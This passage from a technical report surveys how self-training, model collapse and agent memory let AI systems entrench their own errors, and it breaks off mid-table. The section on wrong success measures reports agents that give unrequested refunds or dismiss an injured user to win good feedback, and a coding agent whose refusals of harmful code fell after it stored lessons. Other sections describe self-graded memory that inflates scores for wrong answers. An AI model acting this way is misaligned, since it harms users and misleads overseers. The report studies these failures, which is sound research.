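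In a further run, He and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on 32 problems for which the original majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right and the model's agreement on them was rising, yet its accuracy on other competition problems had improved. An assistant whose users ask the same questions every day could likewise become fixed in wrong answers to them, and a test of its general ability wouldn't reveal the problem.

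The evidence on fixed labels is also mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues found little loss of accuracy with fixed labels over longer training. Freezing the labels may trade some learning for stability.

### Model collapse and the value of original data

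Voting narrows a model's answers by design, but training on generated text can narrow them even without a vote or reward. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. Each generation of a model produces text that pollutes the training data of the next. Rare material disappears first. Later, the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

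Sampling alone can make a model lose a fact that its predecessor could produce. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that a model writes, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those sentences. There is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If that happens and the successor learns exactly what is in its training data, it will never produce the fact, and neither will any model trained only on its output.

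Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with OPT-125m, a very small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text written by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. The model fine-tuned on the real text had an average perplexity of 34. When later generations trained on none of that text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The second experiment also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text wasn't the only difference.

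Critics replied that discarding the original data was unrealistic. Shafayat and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and others that proposed accumulating real and synthetic data instead. Much of the later disagreement is about how much original data a developer needs to keep and what counts as collapse.

There is little dispute about complete replacement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and points to a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a minimum for the damage in a simplified case, where the data follow a bell-shaped distribution:

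expected distance from the original data ≥ 1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn))

T is the number of generations, d is the effective number of dimensions in the data, and n is the smallest sample size. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the minimum distance is about 0.002 after 10 generations and 0.22 after 100. According to the same paper, retaining even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively.

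*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. A little real data could still prevent runaway decline, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Definitions of collapse differ on whether such a model has collapsed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it performs much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model could be stable from one generation to the next and still meet that definition.

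The case for keeping original data is therefore strong, although its advocates haven't established a minimum share of original data that works in every setting. The case also applies to generated replay, in which a model trains on its predecessor's text to avoid forgetting. Without some original text, repeated rounds of generated replay come close to replacing the original data completely.

Keeping the original data preserves rare material, but false pseudo-labels still accumulate alongside it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a fuller remedy, in which a strong labeller supplies verified answers to each new batch of synthetic questions and the developer fine-tunes the same base model afresh on all the verified data gathered so far. This prevents mistakes in one round's weights from passing directly to the next, but the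 developer has to repeat the fine-tuning every round. Any wrong answer the labeller misses also stays in the training data for every later round.

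## How stored experience repeats past mistakes

An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can entrench its errors without any training. Many agents save a record of each attempt in an external memory, with the task, what the agent did and a score. When a similar task arrives, the agent retrieves the closest records and tends to imitate them.

Suppose a company asks an agent to count its active customers by querying a database. The agent fails to exclude closed accounts, judges the result plausible and saves the attempt as a success. A month later, someone asks how many active customers are in France. The agent retrieves the earlier query, adapts it and includes closed accounts again. The memory now holds two examples of the same mistake, both recorded as successes, and other agents that share the memory may copy them.

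It matters where a record's usefulness score comes from. *MemRL* (2026) describes a system that finds relevant records in memory, picks those with the highest estimated usefulness, and updates the estimates using feedback from the environment. Many tasks provide no such feedback, so the agent or another model has to supply the score.

### Imitation of similar cases

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this imitation in three agents. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. The researchers measured how similar each task was to the task in a retrieved record, and how similar the agent's output was to the recorded output. When the tasks were very similar, the outputs usually were too, a pattern they call experience-following.

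Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. A second test on the driving agent gives better evidence. The researchers retrieved the same examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. The corrected version's lead kept growing when the agent stored every attempt or when an automatic evaluator chose what to store. With a strict evaluator, which represents human judgement, the agent started behind the corrected version but overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks.

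Xiong and colleagues also tested whether deleting records later could make up for a weak write gate. One of their rules applies once the agent has retrieved a record more than a set number of times. The system then averages the evaluator's scores for the tasks that used the record, and deletes the record if the average is too low. Later tasks thus provide evidence about the quality of earlier records without extra work. The table gives accuracy for the patient-record and network agents and the success rate for the driving agent.

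| Agent | Automatic evaluator, no deletion | Automatic evaluator, with deletion | Strict evaluator, no deletion | Strict evaluator, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 31.35% | 32.04% | 38.89% | 42.65% |
| Driving | 37.04% | 34.02% | 50.94% | 51.81% |
| Network attacks | 60.67% | 53.08% | 63.33% | 67.67% |

The same evaluator controlled both storage and deletion. Deletion helped all three agents when the evaluator was strict but made two of them worse when it was automatic, because a poor evaluator also deletes good records. For the driving agent, the quality of the records also mattered more than their number. Without deletion, it ended with 1,161 records under the automatic evaluator and 1,178 under the strict one, but its success rate was almost 14 points higher with the strict one.

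Strict evaluation also allows a much smaller memory. When the researchers also deleted rarely used records, the patient-record agent reached 42.88% accuracy with 248 records, compared with 38.89% with 1,012 records when they deleted none.

Some of the deleted records looked correct but made poor examples. Their tasks closely resembled new tasks that required different outputs. A gate that checks only whether an attempt succeeded would admit these records, and their weakness would appear only when the agent reused them.

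### Why self-graded scores favour plausible mistakes

An agent that grades its own work applies much the same knowledge that produced the answer. If it wrongly believes that closed accounts count as active, it will probably approve a query that includes them. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. With a gate that stores whatever the model approves, those wrong answers enter memory. The researchers warn against using these percentages to rank the models, because they didn't establish the correct answers in the same way for each one.

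They define a memory's inflation as

b = r − U

where r is the stored grade and U is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An approved wrong answer therefore has b = 1. Memory reward inflation occurs when wrong memories receive scores that are too high and the most overrated ones have the most influence on later tasks.

A wrong memory's influence depends on how often the system retrieves it and how much the agent relies on it. If retrieval favours high scores, an inflated score makes a wrong memory appear more often. In one common scheme, a memory's chance of retrieval is proportional to e^(score/T), where T controls how strongly the score matters. With T = 0.5, raising a wrong memory's score from 0 to 1 multiplies its weight by about 7.4. If retrieval ignores scores but the agent can see them, an inflated score still makes the agent more likely to follow a bad example.

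Rescaling the scores can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score. If both have a score of 1, any formula that uses only the score gives them the same new value. Telling them apart requires more information about each memory.

### Why a second judge may not help

A second model could supply that information, but it only helps if its mistakes differ from the agent's. Suppose an agent produces 100 wrong answers and approves 40 of them, and a second model, acting as judge, would approve 30 of the same 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will approve about 12 of the agent's 40 and catch the other 28. If all 30 of the judge's mistakes are among the agent's 40, the judge is just as accurate overall but catches only 10.

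Asadolahi and colleagues call their formal condition the Error-Independence Assumption. If V is the verifier's score, its error is ν = V − U. A useful verifier needs a high correlation between V and U, so that it tracks the truth, and a low correlation between ν and b, so that it doesn't repeat the inflation. The system then moves each stored score Q part of the way towards V:

new Q = Q − α(Q − V)

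To see how much this can help, they split the verifier's error into a part that follows the inflation and an unrelated part η:

ν = βb + η

With the best choice of α, and for β between 0 and 1, the correction removes this share of the variance in inflation:

share removed = (1 − β)² / [(1 − β)² + Var(η)/Var(b)]

Suppose Var(η) is half of Var(b). A verifier with β = 0 can remove 67% of the variance, while one with β = 0.8 can remove only 7%. If β is 1 or more, moving the scores towards the verifier's can't reduce the variance.

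The researchers tested several verifiers on 300 factual memories from Claude Haiku 4.5. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Verifier | Correlation of its errors with the inflation | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of stored scores with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
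| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Adding judges didn't help much because the two strongest judges' errors had a correlation of 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

Haiku had marked 144 of the 300 answers as correct, but only 15 of those 144 were. The system used retrieved evidence to demote 123 of them while keeping all 15 correct answers, which cut the share of wrong answers among the trusted memories from 90% to 29%. Demoting 123 at random would have removed about 13 of the 15 correct answers.

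This is strong evidence that outside information can remove errors from a memory, but weaker evidence that independence itself caused the improvement, because the retrieval verifier was also far more accurate than the others and no verifier combined high accuracy with strongly correlated errors. The proof rules out any benefit only when β is at least 1. With correlations of about 0.3, these judges probably have a β well below 1, and GPT-5.4 did help a little.

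### The text-to-SQL test

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested whether inflation affects an agent's work. They used BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries in SQL. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts, planned and wrote a query, graded it, and stored the attempt. The researchers counted a query as correct if it returned the same results as a reference query, which the agent never saw.

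They compared an agent without memory, an agent with self-graded memory and an agent whose scores were corrected by a method they call LUCID. LUCID changes the stored score but keeps the record, so the agent can still see the attempt as an example of what not to do. It flags a query as suspicious in any of three cases:

- The query fails, takes too long or gives different results when run twice.
- The query returns nothing when the question expects an answer.
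- The query searches for a name or similar value that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old attempt.

| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Corrected memory | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory was still better than no memory, although the inflated scores reduced its benefit. Correcting the scores added 2.9 points on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero in both runs. But there were only two runs, and the gain in the second was twice that in the first. The test also didn't include a comparison where the system demoted the same number of records at random.

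LUCID missed many wrong queries, but about 90% of the records it flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all records. Demoting the records a detector flags helps if the share that are wrong exceeds h/(g + h), where g is the benefit of demoting a wrong record and h is the harm of demoting a correct one. If g and h are equal, the threshold is 50%.

The evidence that errors compounded during the test is less convincing. The self-grader accepted 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones. For an agent with error rate e, the contamination formula from the start of this report gives

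contamination = 0.76e / [0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)]

The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved records was a trusted mistake, and failed more often as the share of trusted mistakes rose. The researchers modelled this as e = 0.32 + 0.38p, where e is the error rate and p is contamination, the share of retrieved records that are trusted mistakes. An error rate of 32% leads to 28% contamination, which raises the error rate to 43%. That raises contamination to 39%, and the cycle continues until contamination settles at about 45%. The actual figure was 42%, which the researchers present as support for their feedback model.

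However, a model with no feedback fits just as well. The agent without memory failed on 47.6% of questions, and putting that error rate into the formula gives 43% contamination. The 32% figure comes only from questions with clean retrieved records, which may have been easier. The researchers found the same upward slope within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, which reduces this concern. But similar questions about the same database can be hard for the same reason, so past failures may partly predict new ones without causing them.

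### When success is the wrong measure

Even an accurate score can reward bad behaviour if it measures the wrong thing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory associates refunds with good feedback, so it starts offering refunds that nobody requested. The feedback is real, but the company wanted to resolve complaints, and refunds are only one way to do that.

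The researchers wrote 40 such histories for sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models as past experience. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated behavior that had earned good feedback, at the expense of the user or the company. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers designed the histories to contain misleading patterns, the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary memories would lead to such mistakes.

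In another experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B stored lessons from three rounds of software repair. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it stored the lessons to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The lessons came from ordinary programming work, so checking each one for factual accuracy might not have prevented this.

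### Lessons that agents ignore

Agents don't always use what they store. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish raw experience, a full record of an earlier attempt, from condensed experience, a short lesson drawn from one or more attempts. They altered each kind and observed whether the agent's performance changed. They emptied the raw records, shuffled them, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They removed the text of the lessons, distorted important details, or replaced the text with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

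Altering the raw records usually reduced performance considerably, while altering the lessons often made little difference. This pattern held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and for several leading commercial models. One of the four agent designs, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them reduced its performance on web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols had a negligible effect, so much of the benefit seems to have come from the extra text itself rather than its content.

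Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents may not use stored lessons. Many lessons are too vague to guide a particular action, models attend more to the immediate task than to retrieved advice, and some tasks require little beyond what the model already knows. On some knowledge-heavy tests, agents were about equally sensitive to both kinds of experience.

An agent that ignores its lessons won't gain much from good ones, and false ones may do it little harm. But the experiments don't show that false lessons are safe, because a plausible false lesson about the current task is harder to dismiss than random symbols or irrelevant advice, which a model can easily ignore. The drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues found could also be partly due to the added text itself, since any long block of programming advice might make a model more willing to write code. Testing this would require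 giving the agent meaningless text of the same length.

Condensed lessons can also do serious harm. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and had a system repeatedly rewrite the lessons drawn from them. With these lessons in memory, GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles it had solved without memory. The solutions were correct, so the rewriting must have introduced the problem, perhaps by turning a remark about one puzzle into a general rule. Rewriting on a different schedule also produced different lessons from the same solutions.

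An agent that kept selected raw records and wrote no lessons did at least as well as every system Zhang tested that rewrote its records. Keeping raw records avoids the errors that summaries introduce, but agents imitate raw records most closely, so a mistake in one is especially likely to be repeated.

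## Using the model's own confidence to decide what to store

The write gate that takes the least compute stores a candidate claim if the model's confidence in it passes a threshold. This gate needs no outside evidence, but it works only if the claims the model is confident in are usually true. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes confidence a less reliable sign of truth, and repeated learning can make it even less reliable.

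### What the gate can measure

A gate can read confidence from at least five signals:

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. A token is a word or part of a word.
- Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match. A related measure, semantic entropy, first groups answers with the same meaning.
- Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase, such as "very high", that the model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
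- A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.
- A self-check asks the model whether the claim is correct and measures the probability of "Yes".

For the self-check, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use the score

confidence = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 75%.

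Token probability can be misleading in long answers. Researchers often take its geometric mean over all the tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 99% and one, the name that answers the question, with 70%. The mean is 95.6%, so the answer passes a 95% threshold even though the name has a probability of only 70%.

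### Calibration and its effect on a threshold

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it holds at 80% are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, usually ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

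ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 28 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.09.

A gate with a 90% threshold would store the 60 confident claims. Its developer would expect 3 of them (5%) to be false, but 12 (20%) are. The ECE understates this problem because it also counts the well-calibrated claims that the gate rejects.

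A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful gate either. A model that gives every claim 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its true claims from its false ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

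### How post-training and reasoning change confidence

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Their counts give the share of false answers among those with an average token probability of at least 95%:

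| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

For Qwen3-8B, post-training would raise the coverage of a gate at this threshold from 18% to 61%, but it would also raise the false-accept rate from 0.4% to 12.8%. The gate would store 2.7 times as many true answers and 35 times as many false ones. The exact increase is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives different counts for this model and only a tenfold rise in confident errors. Part of the rise comes from the chat format, but with a plain prompt the post-trained model still made about four times as many confident errors as the base model.

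Sampling more answers did not reliably expose confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question that a post-trained model had confidently got wrong, the model repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. Changing the training objective to limit overconfidence removed up to 35% of confident errors compared with standard preference training, so most remained.

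Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. If 70% of the examples of a question have answer A, supervised training reaches its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of whichever answer earns more reward, even if the advantage is small. This explanation is consistent with the damage preference training does to calibration, but supervised training calibrates a model only when its examples reflect the real frequencies. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that fine-tuning often changed confidence for reasons unrelated to the quality of the output.

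A model that checks its own claims can be biased in their favor. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as a message from the user. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared as the model's own. A gate can easily reduce this bias by presenting every candidate claim as someone else's, although this gives the model no new information about whether the claim is true.

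Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on a model's confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 questions, some deliberately unanswerable without special access. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. But *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning training made models write more hesitantly without lowering their internal confidence. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on when the confidence is used. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), it produced the best signal for choosing among finished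 solutions, while other training methods gave better signals before or during the reasoning.

Recent commercial models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. On ConfidenceBench, where lower scores are better, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random with 25% confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that high stated confidence was an unsafe threshold for trusting most models' answers on proof tasks, though GPT-5.2 was nearly always right when it was most confident.

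Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked newer models questions about financial documents. When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 98.5%, but only 83% were correct. A 90% threshold would have filtered out nothing and stored 21 wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. The test was small, with 41 questions asked three times each, and it probably overstates the errors because its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. Even so, a threshold that suits one current model can fail on another.

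### When the signals disagree

Combining several confidence signals is difficult because they measure different things. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four of them through the same short conversations. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions, and the user then challenged each answer and proposed a wrong one. The table covers 195 questions.

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
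|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Self-check | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Stated confidence was about 30 points too low both before and after the challenge, because accuracy and confidence fell by about the same amount. Its apparent improvement therefore doesn't reflect better calibration. Token probability and the probe became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and only the self-check kept its AUROC.

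The self-check's confidence also fell, by an average of 0.85, when the user talked the model out of a correct answer, which means it usually rejected the wrong answer the model had just given. This is good evidence for self-checking claims that come up in conversation. But the weights hadn't changed, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to recognise the mistake. It might not have that knowledge after a falsehood has been written into its weights.

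The probe, which Tran trained on the first answers and then froze, behaved differently. When the user merely asked again, its confidence rose on answers that stayed wrong. This held on questions outside the probe's training set for Qwen2.5-7B and, with less support, for Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. Most of the study was exploratory, and the exact pattern of disagreement varied between models. There is stronger support for the general conclusion that a threshold set for one signal doesn't carry over to another.

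Two other papers suggest why stated confidence is a poor guide. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later give or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated stated confidence to internal components that responded to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was correct.

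### Checking a fact and recalling it

Self-checking appeals to designers partly because models can often recognise a correct fact that they can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this the factual generation-verification gap. To study it, they invented 150 facts, such as a drug that cures a fictional disease, and wrote ten versions of each. They used these sentences to train eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then tested whether each model could supply the missing answer, accept the correct answer, and reject a wrong one.

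The models learned to verify the invented facts before they could generate them. Davidson and colleagues then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Generation accuracy collapsed, while verification accuracy declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher level. Verification held up better in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. This levelling off could not be predicted from the models' loss on the original sentences, which kept rising after verification had stabilised.

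In a third phase, the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences. The models learned to generate the new answers and stopped generating the old ones, but they still verified both as correct. An assistant trained first on a June deadline and then on a September one could therefore approve either date if it used a self-check to decide what to store.

Commercial models showed a similar gap on real facts. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the correct score 50% of the time, but it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. If this self-check decided what to store, it would keep 80% of the correct scores and 12% of the wrong ones. If 30% of the candidate scores were wrong, only about 6% of the stored scores would be, so the check would be useful even though the model could recall only half the scores.

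The result doesn't extend to every kind of claim. On winning lottery numbers, which get little coverage, the models never became reliable at both accepting true statements and rejecting false ones. They were also worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten, so plausible errors were more likely to get through. Smaller versions of the models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones, so using a small model as the filter to save compute is risky. More reasoning made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements, so it didn't fix the problem.

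A self-check also seems less effective on the model's own mistakes than on errors supplied by others. In the memory experiments by Asadolahi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 approved 41% of its own wrong answers, compared with 12% of the wrong basketball scores that Davidson and colleagues supplied. The questions were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Why a learning model grades its own past decisions

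The models in Davidson and colleagues' experiment learned to verify invented facts, all of which were false in the real world. Some could still verify a fact after they could no longer produce it. This lasting ability is a danger as well as an advantage, because it preserves whatever the model was trained on, including earlier mistakes.

As explained earlier, training makes a stored claim more probable whether or not it is true. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) provides related evidence. In every model tested, changing an answer took a stronger disturbance to the model's internal activations, on average, after training on facts from Wikipedia.

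Suppose a model holds a false claim at 60% confidence and a loose gate lets the model store it. If each write doubles the model's odds that the claim is true, its confidence reaches 96% after four writes. The claim could be written that many times by re-entering through the system's own files and summaries. A developer who later audited the stored claims with a strict 95% threshold would keep this one, although no new evidence had appeared. The doubling is hypothetical, and none of these experiments measured how a gate's calibration changes over many writes.

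An external memory can cause the same problem without changing the weights. If the system retrieves an old record while the model is judging a new claim that matches it, the model may just be agreeing with the record. In Tran's study, a bare statement of a wrong answer turned 77 of Qwen2.5-7B's roughly 119 correct answers into wrong ones. The gate should therefore test the claim without the memory in the model's input.

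### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and use it to assess every candidate claim, since later writes can't raise its confidence. But this requires extra computing, and the copy retains the original model's misconceptions and stays confident in facts that have since changed. It also can't confirm discoveries made after its training, so a strict threshold would exclude much of what the system is supposed to learn. Developers must freeze the whole model to get this protection. Tran froze only the probe, and its readings still changed because they depended on the model's activations in the conversation.

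Another remedy is to recalibrate the model on fresh labelled data. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on labelled examples from seven tasks, which reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. But fine-tuning can also make the model less accurate. Training on the original solutions to a set of mathematics problems lowered accuracy on that task from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions written by the model raised it to 94.6%.

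Labelling is the main expense. To confirm that claims the model holds with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, within about two percentage points, a developer needs roughly 450 labelled claims at that confidence level. The developer has to repeat this check as the model learns, using the kinds of claims it now receives, because calibration on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that earlier calibration training methods still left models highly confident in wrong answers on unfamiliar tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration across 16 tests after training models to match confidence targets based on their own sampled answers, but it used a fixed set of tests, not a stream of new claims.

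The third remedy, abstention, lets the model decline to answer. Tran offered this option to Qwen2.5-7B after it had answered each question twice. The model declined 94% of the questions it had got wrong both times, but also 62% of those it had got right both times. A gate that stored only the remaining answers would have reduced the share of false ones from 42% to about 10%, but lost most of the correct answers.

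When confidence is low, a gate can defer a claim and look for outside evidence instead of discarding it. Xie and colleagues used their calibrated scores to decide when to retrieve documents for trivia questions, and gained 95% of the possible improvement in accuracy with 58% of the retrievals. This saves effort, but a gate would still accept confident mistakes without checking them.

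## Checking claims with tools, retrieval and other models before storing them

Catching a model's confident mistakes requires a verifier that has information the model lacks, such as a document from a trusted source or the result of running a program. Few memory systems have such a verifier. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls validation "the missing gate". It found 87 works that dealt with validation at all, and most of these only filtered records at retrieval.

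### What each verifier can establish

The table begins with verifiers that apply fixed rules and ends with those that use judgement.

| Verifier | Input | Verdict | False claims that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | Valid or invalid | Claims that the formal statement misrepresents |
| Program execution | Code with tests, or a calculation | Pass, fail or a computed result | Errors that the tests don't cover |
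| Database lookup | A query based on the claim | Match, mismatch or no record | Errors in the database, or a match with the wrong record |
| Retrieved documents | The claim and passages from a search | Supported, contradicted or neither | Errors the documents repeat, or whose corrections the search missed |
| Another language model | The claim, with or without evidence | A verdict or score | Misconceptions that both models share |
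| Person | The claim and any evidence | A verdict, often with a reason | Oversights and errors outside the person's knowledge |

A proof checker gives the most certain result, but only about the formal statement it receives. Suppose a system checks the false claim that the same manager looks after every customer, and a language model translates this as "every customer has a manager". The translation may be true and easy to prove from the company's records. The checker then accepts the proof, and the system stores the original false claim.

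Program execution has a similar limit. A discount function can pass every test and still be wrong for orders above £100 if no test includes such an order. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes a verification layer for agents, points out that a fixed check gives repeatable verdicts but misses any error its rule doesn't cover. Its design uses language models only for questions that no fixed check can answer. The controlling program enforces every verdict, so the agent can't overrule a rejection.

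Another language model can assess almost any claim, but it helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. It may also reject a well-sourced update that conflicts with its training. Tools can improve its judgement. In *T1*, Kang et al. (2026) found that small models checked solutions more accurately when they could use external tools.

People can weigh unfamiliar evidence, but their time is expensive. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had annotators check 1,913 claims from language models' answers against web pages, at about $7.50 a claim. Two more annotators then rechecked 50 of the claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94%. These two already had the relevant passage, so agreement might be lower if each person had to find the evidence.

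### Running code before the vote

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, added program execution to the voting loop described earlier. Test-time reinforcement learning is that loop run on the very questions the model has to answer. Their version works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and software extracts the final answer from each.
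2. A verifier model reads the problem and one solution, then writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. Its instructions tell it not to assume that the solution is correct.
3. An interpreter runs the program. The solution passes if the program's result matches its answer.
4. Each solution that passes gets ω votes and every other solution gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.
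5. The system trains the model on 32 of the solutions, rewarding those that end in the pseudo-label.

Suppose 30 of the 64 solutions give the same wrong answer and 20 give the right one. The verifier passes 3 of the 30 and 10 of the 20, and ω is 5. The wrong answer gets 27 + (3 × 5) = 42 votes, while the right one gets 10 + (10 × 5) = 60 and becomes the label. If the verifier had passed 10 of the wrong solutions, their answer would have won with 70 votes. The method also fails if none of the 64 solutions reaches the right answer.

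Liao and colleagues report that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. The table covers three sets of mathematics problems, from easiest to hardest. The results are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, except in the last column, which averages the gains of five models. The second column comes from a vote among 16 answers without self-training.

| Problems | Majority answer wrong | Labels changed by verification | Accuracy, ordinary voting | Accuracy, verified voting | Average gain, five models |
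|---|---|---|---|---|---|
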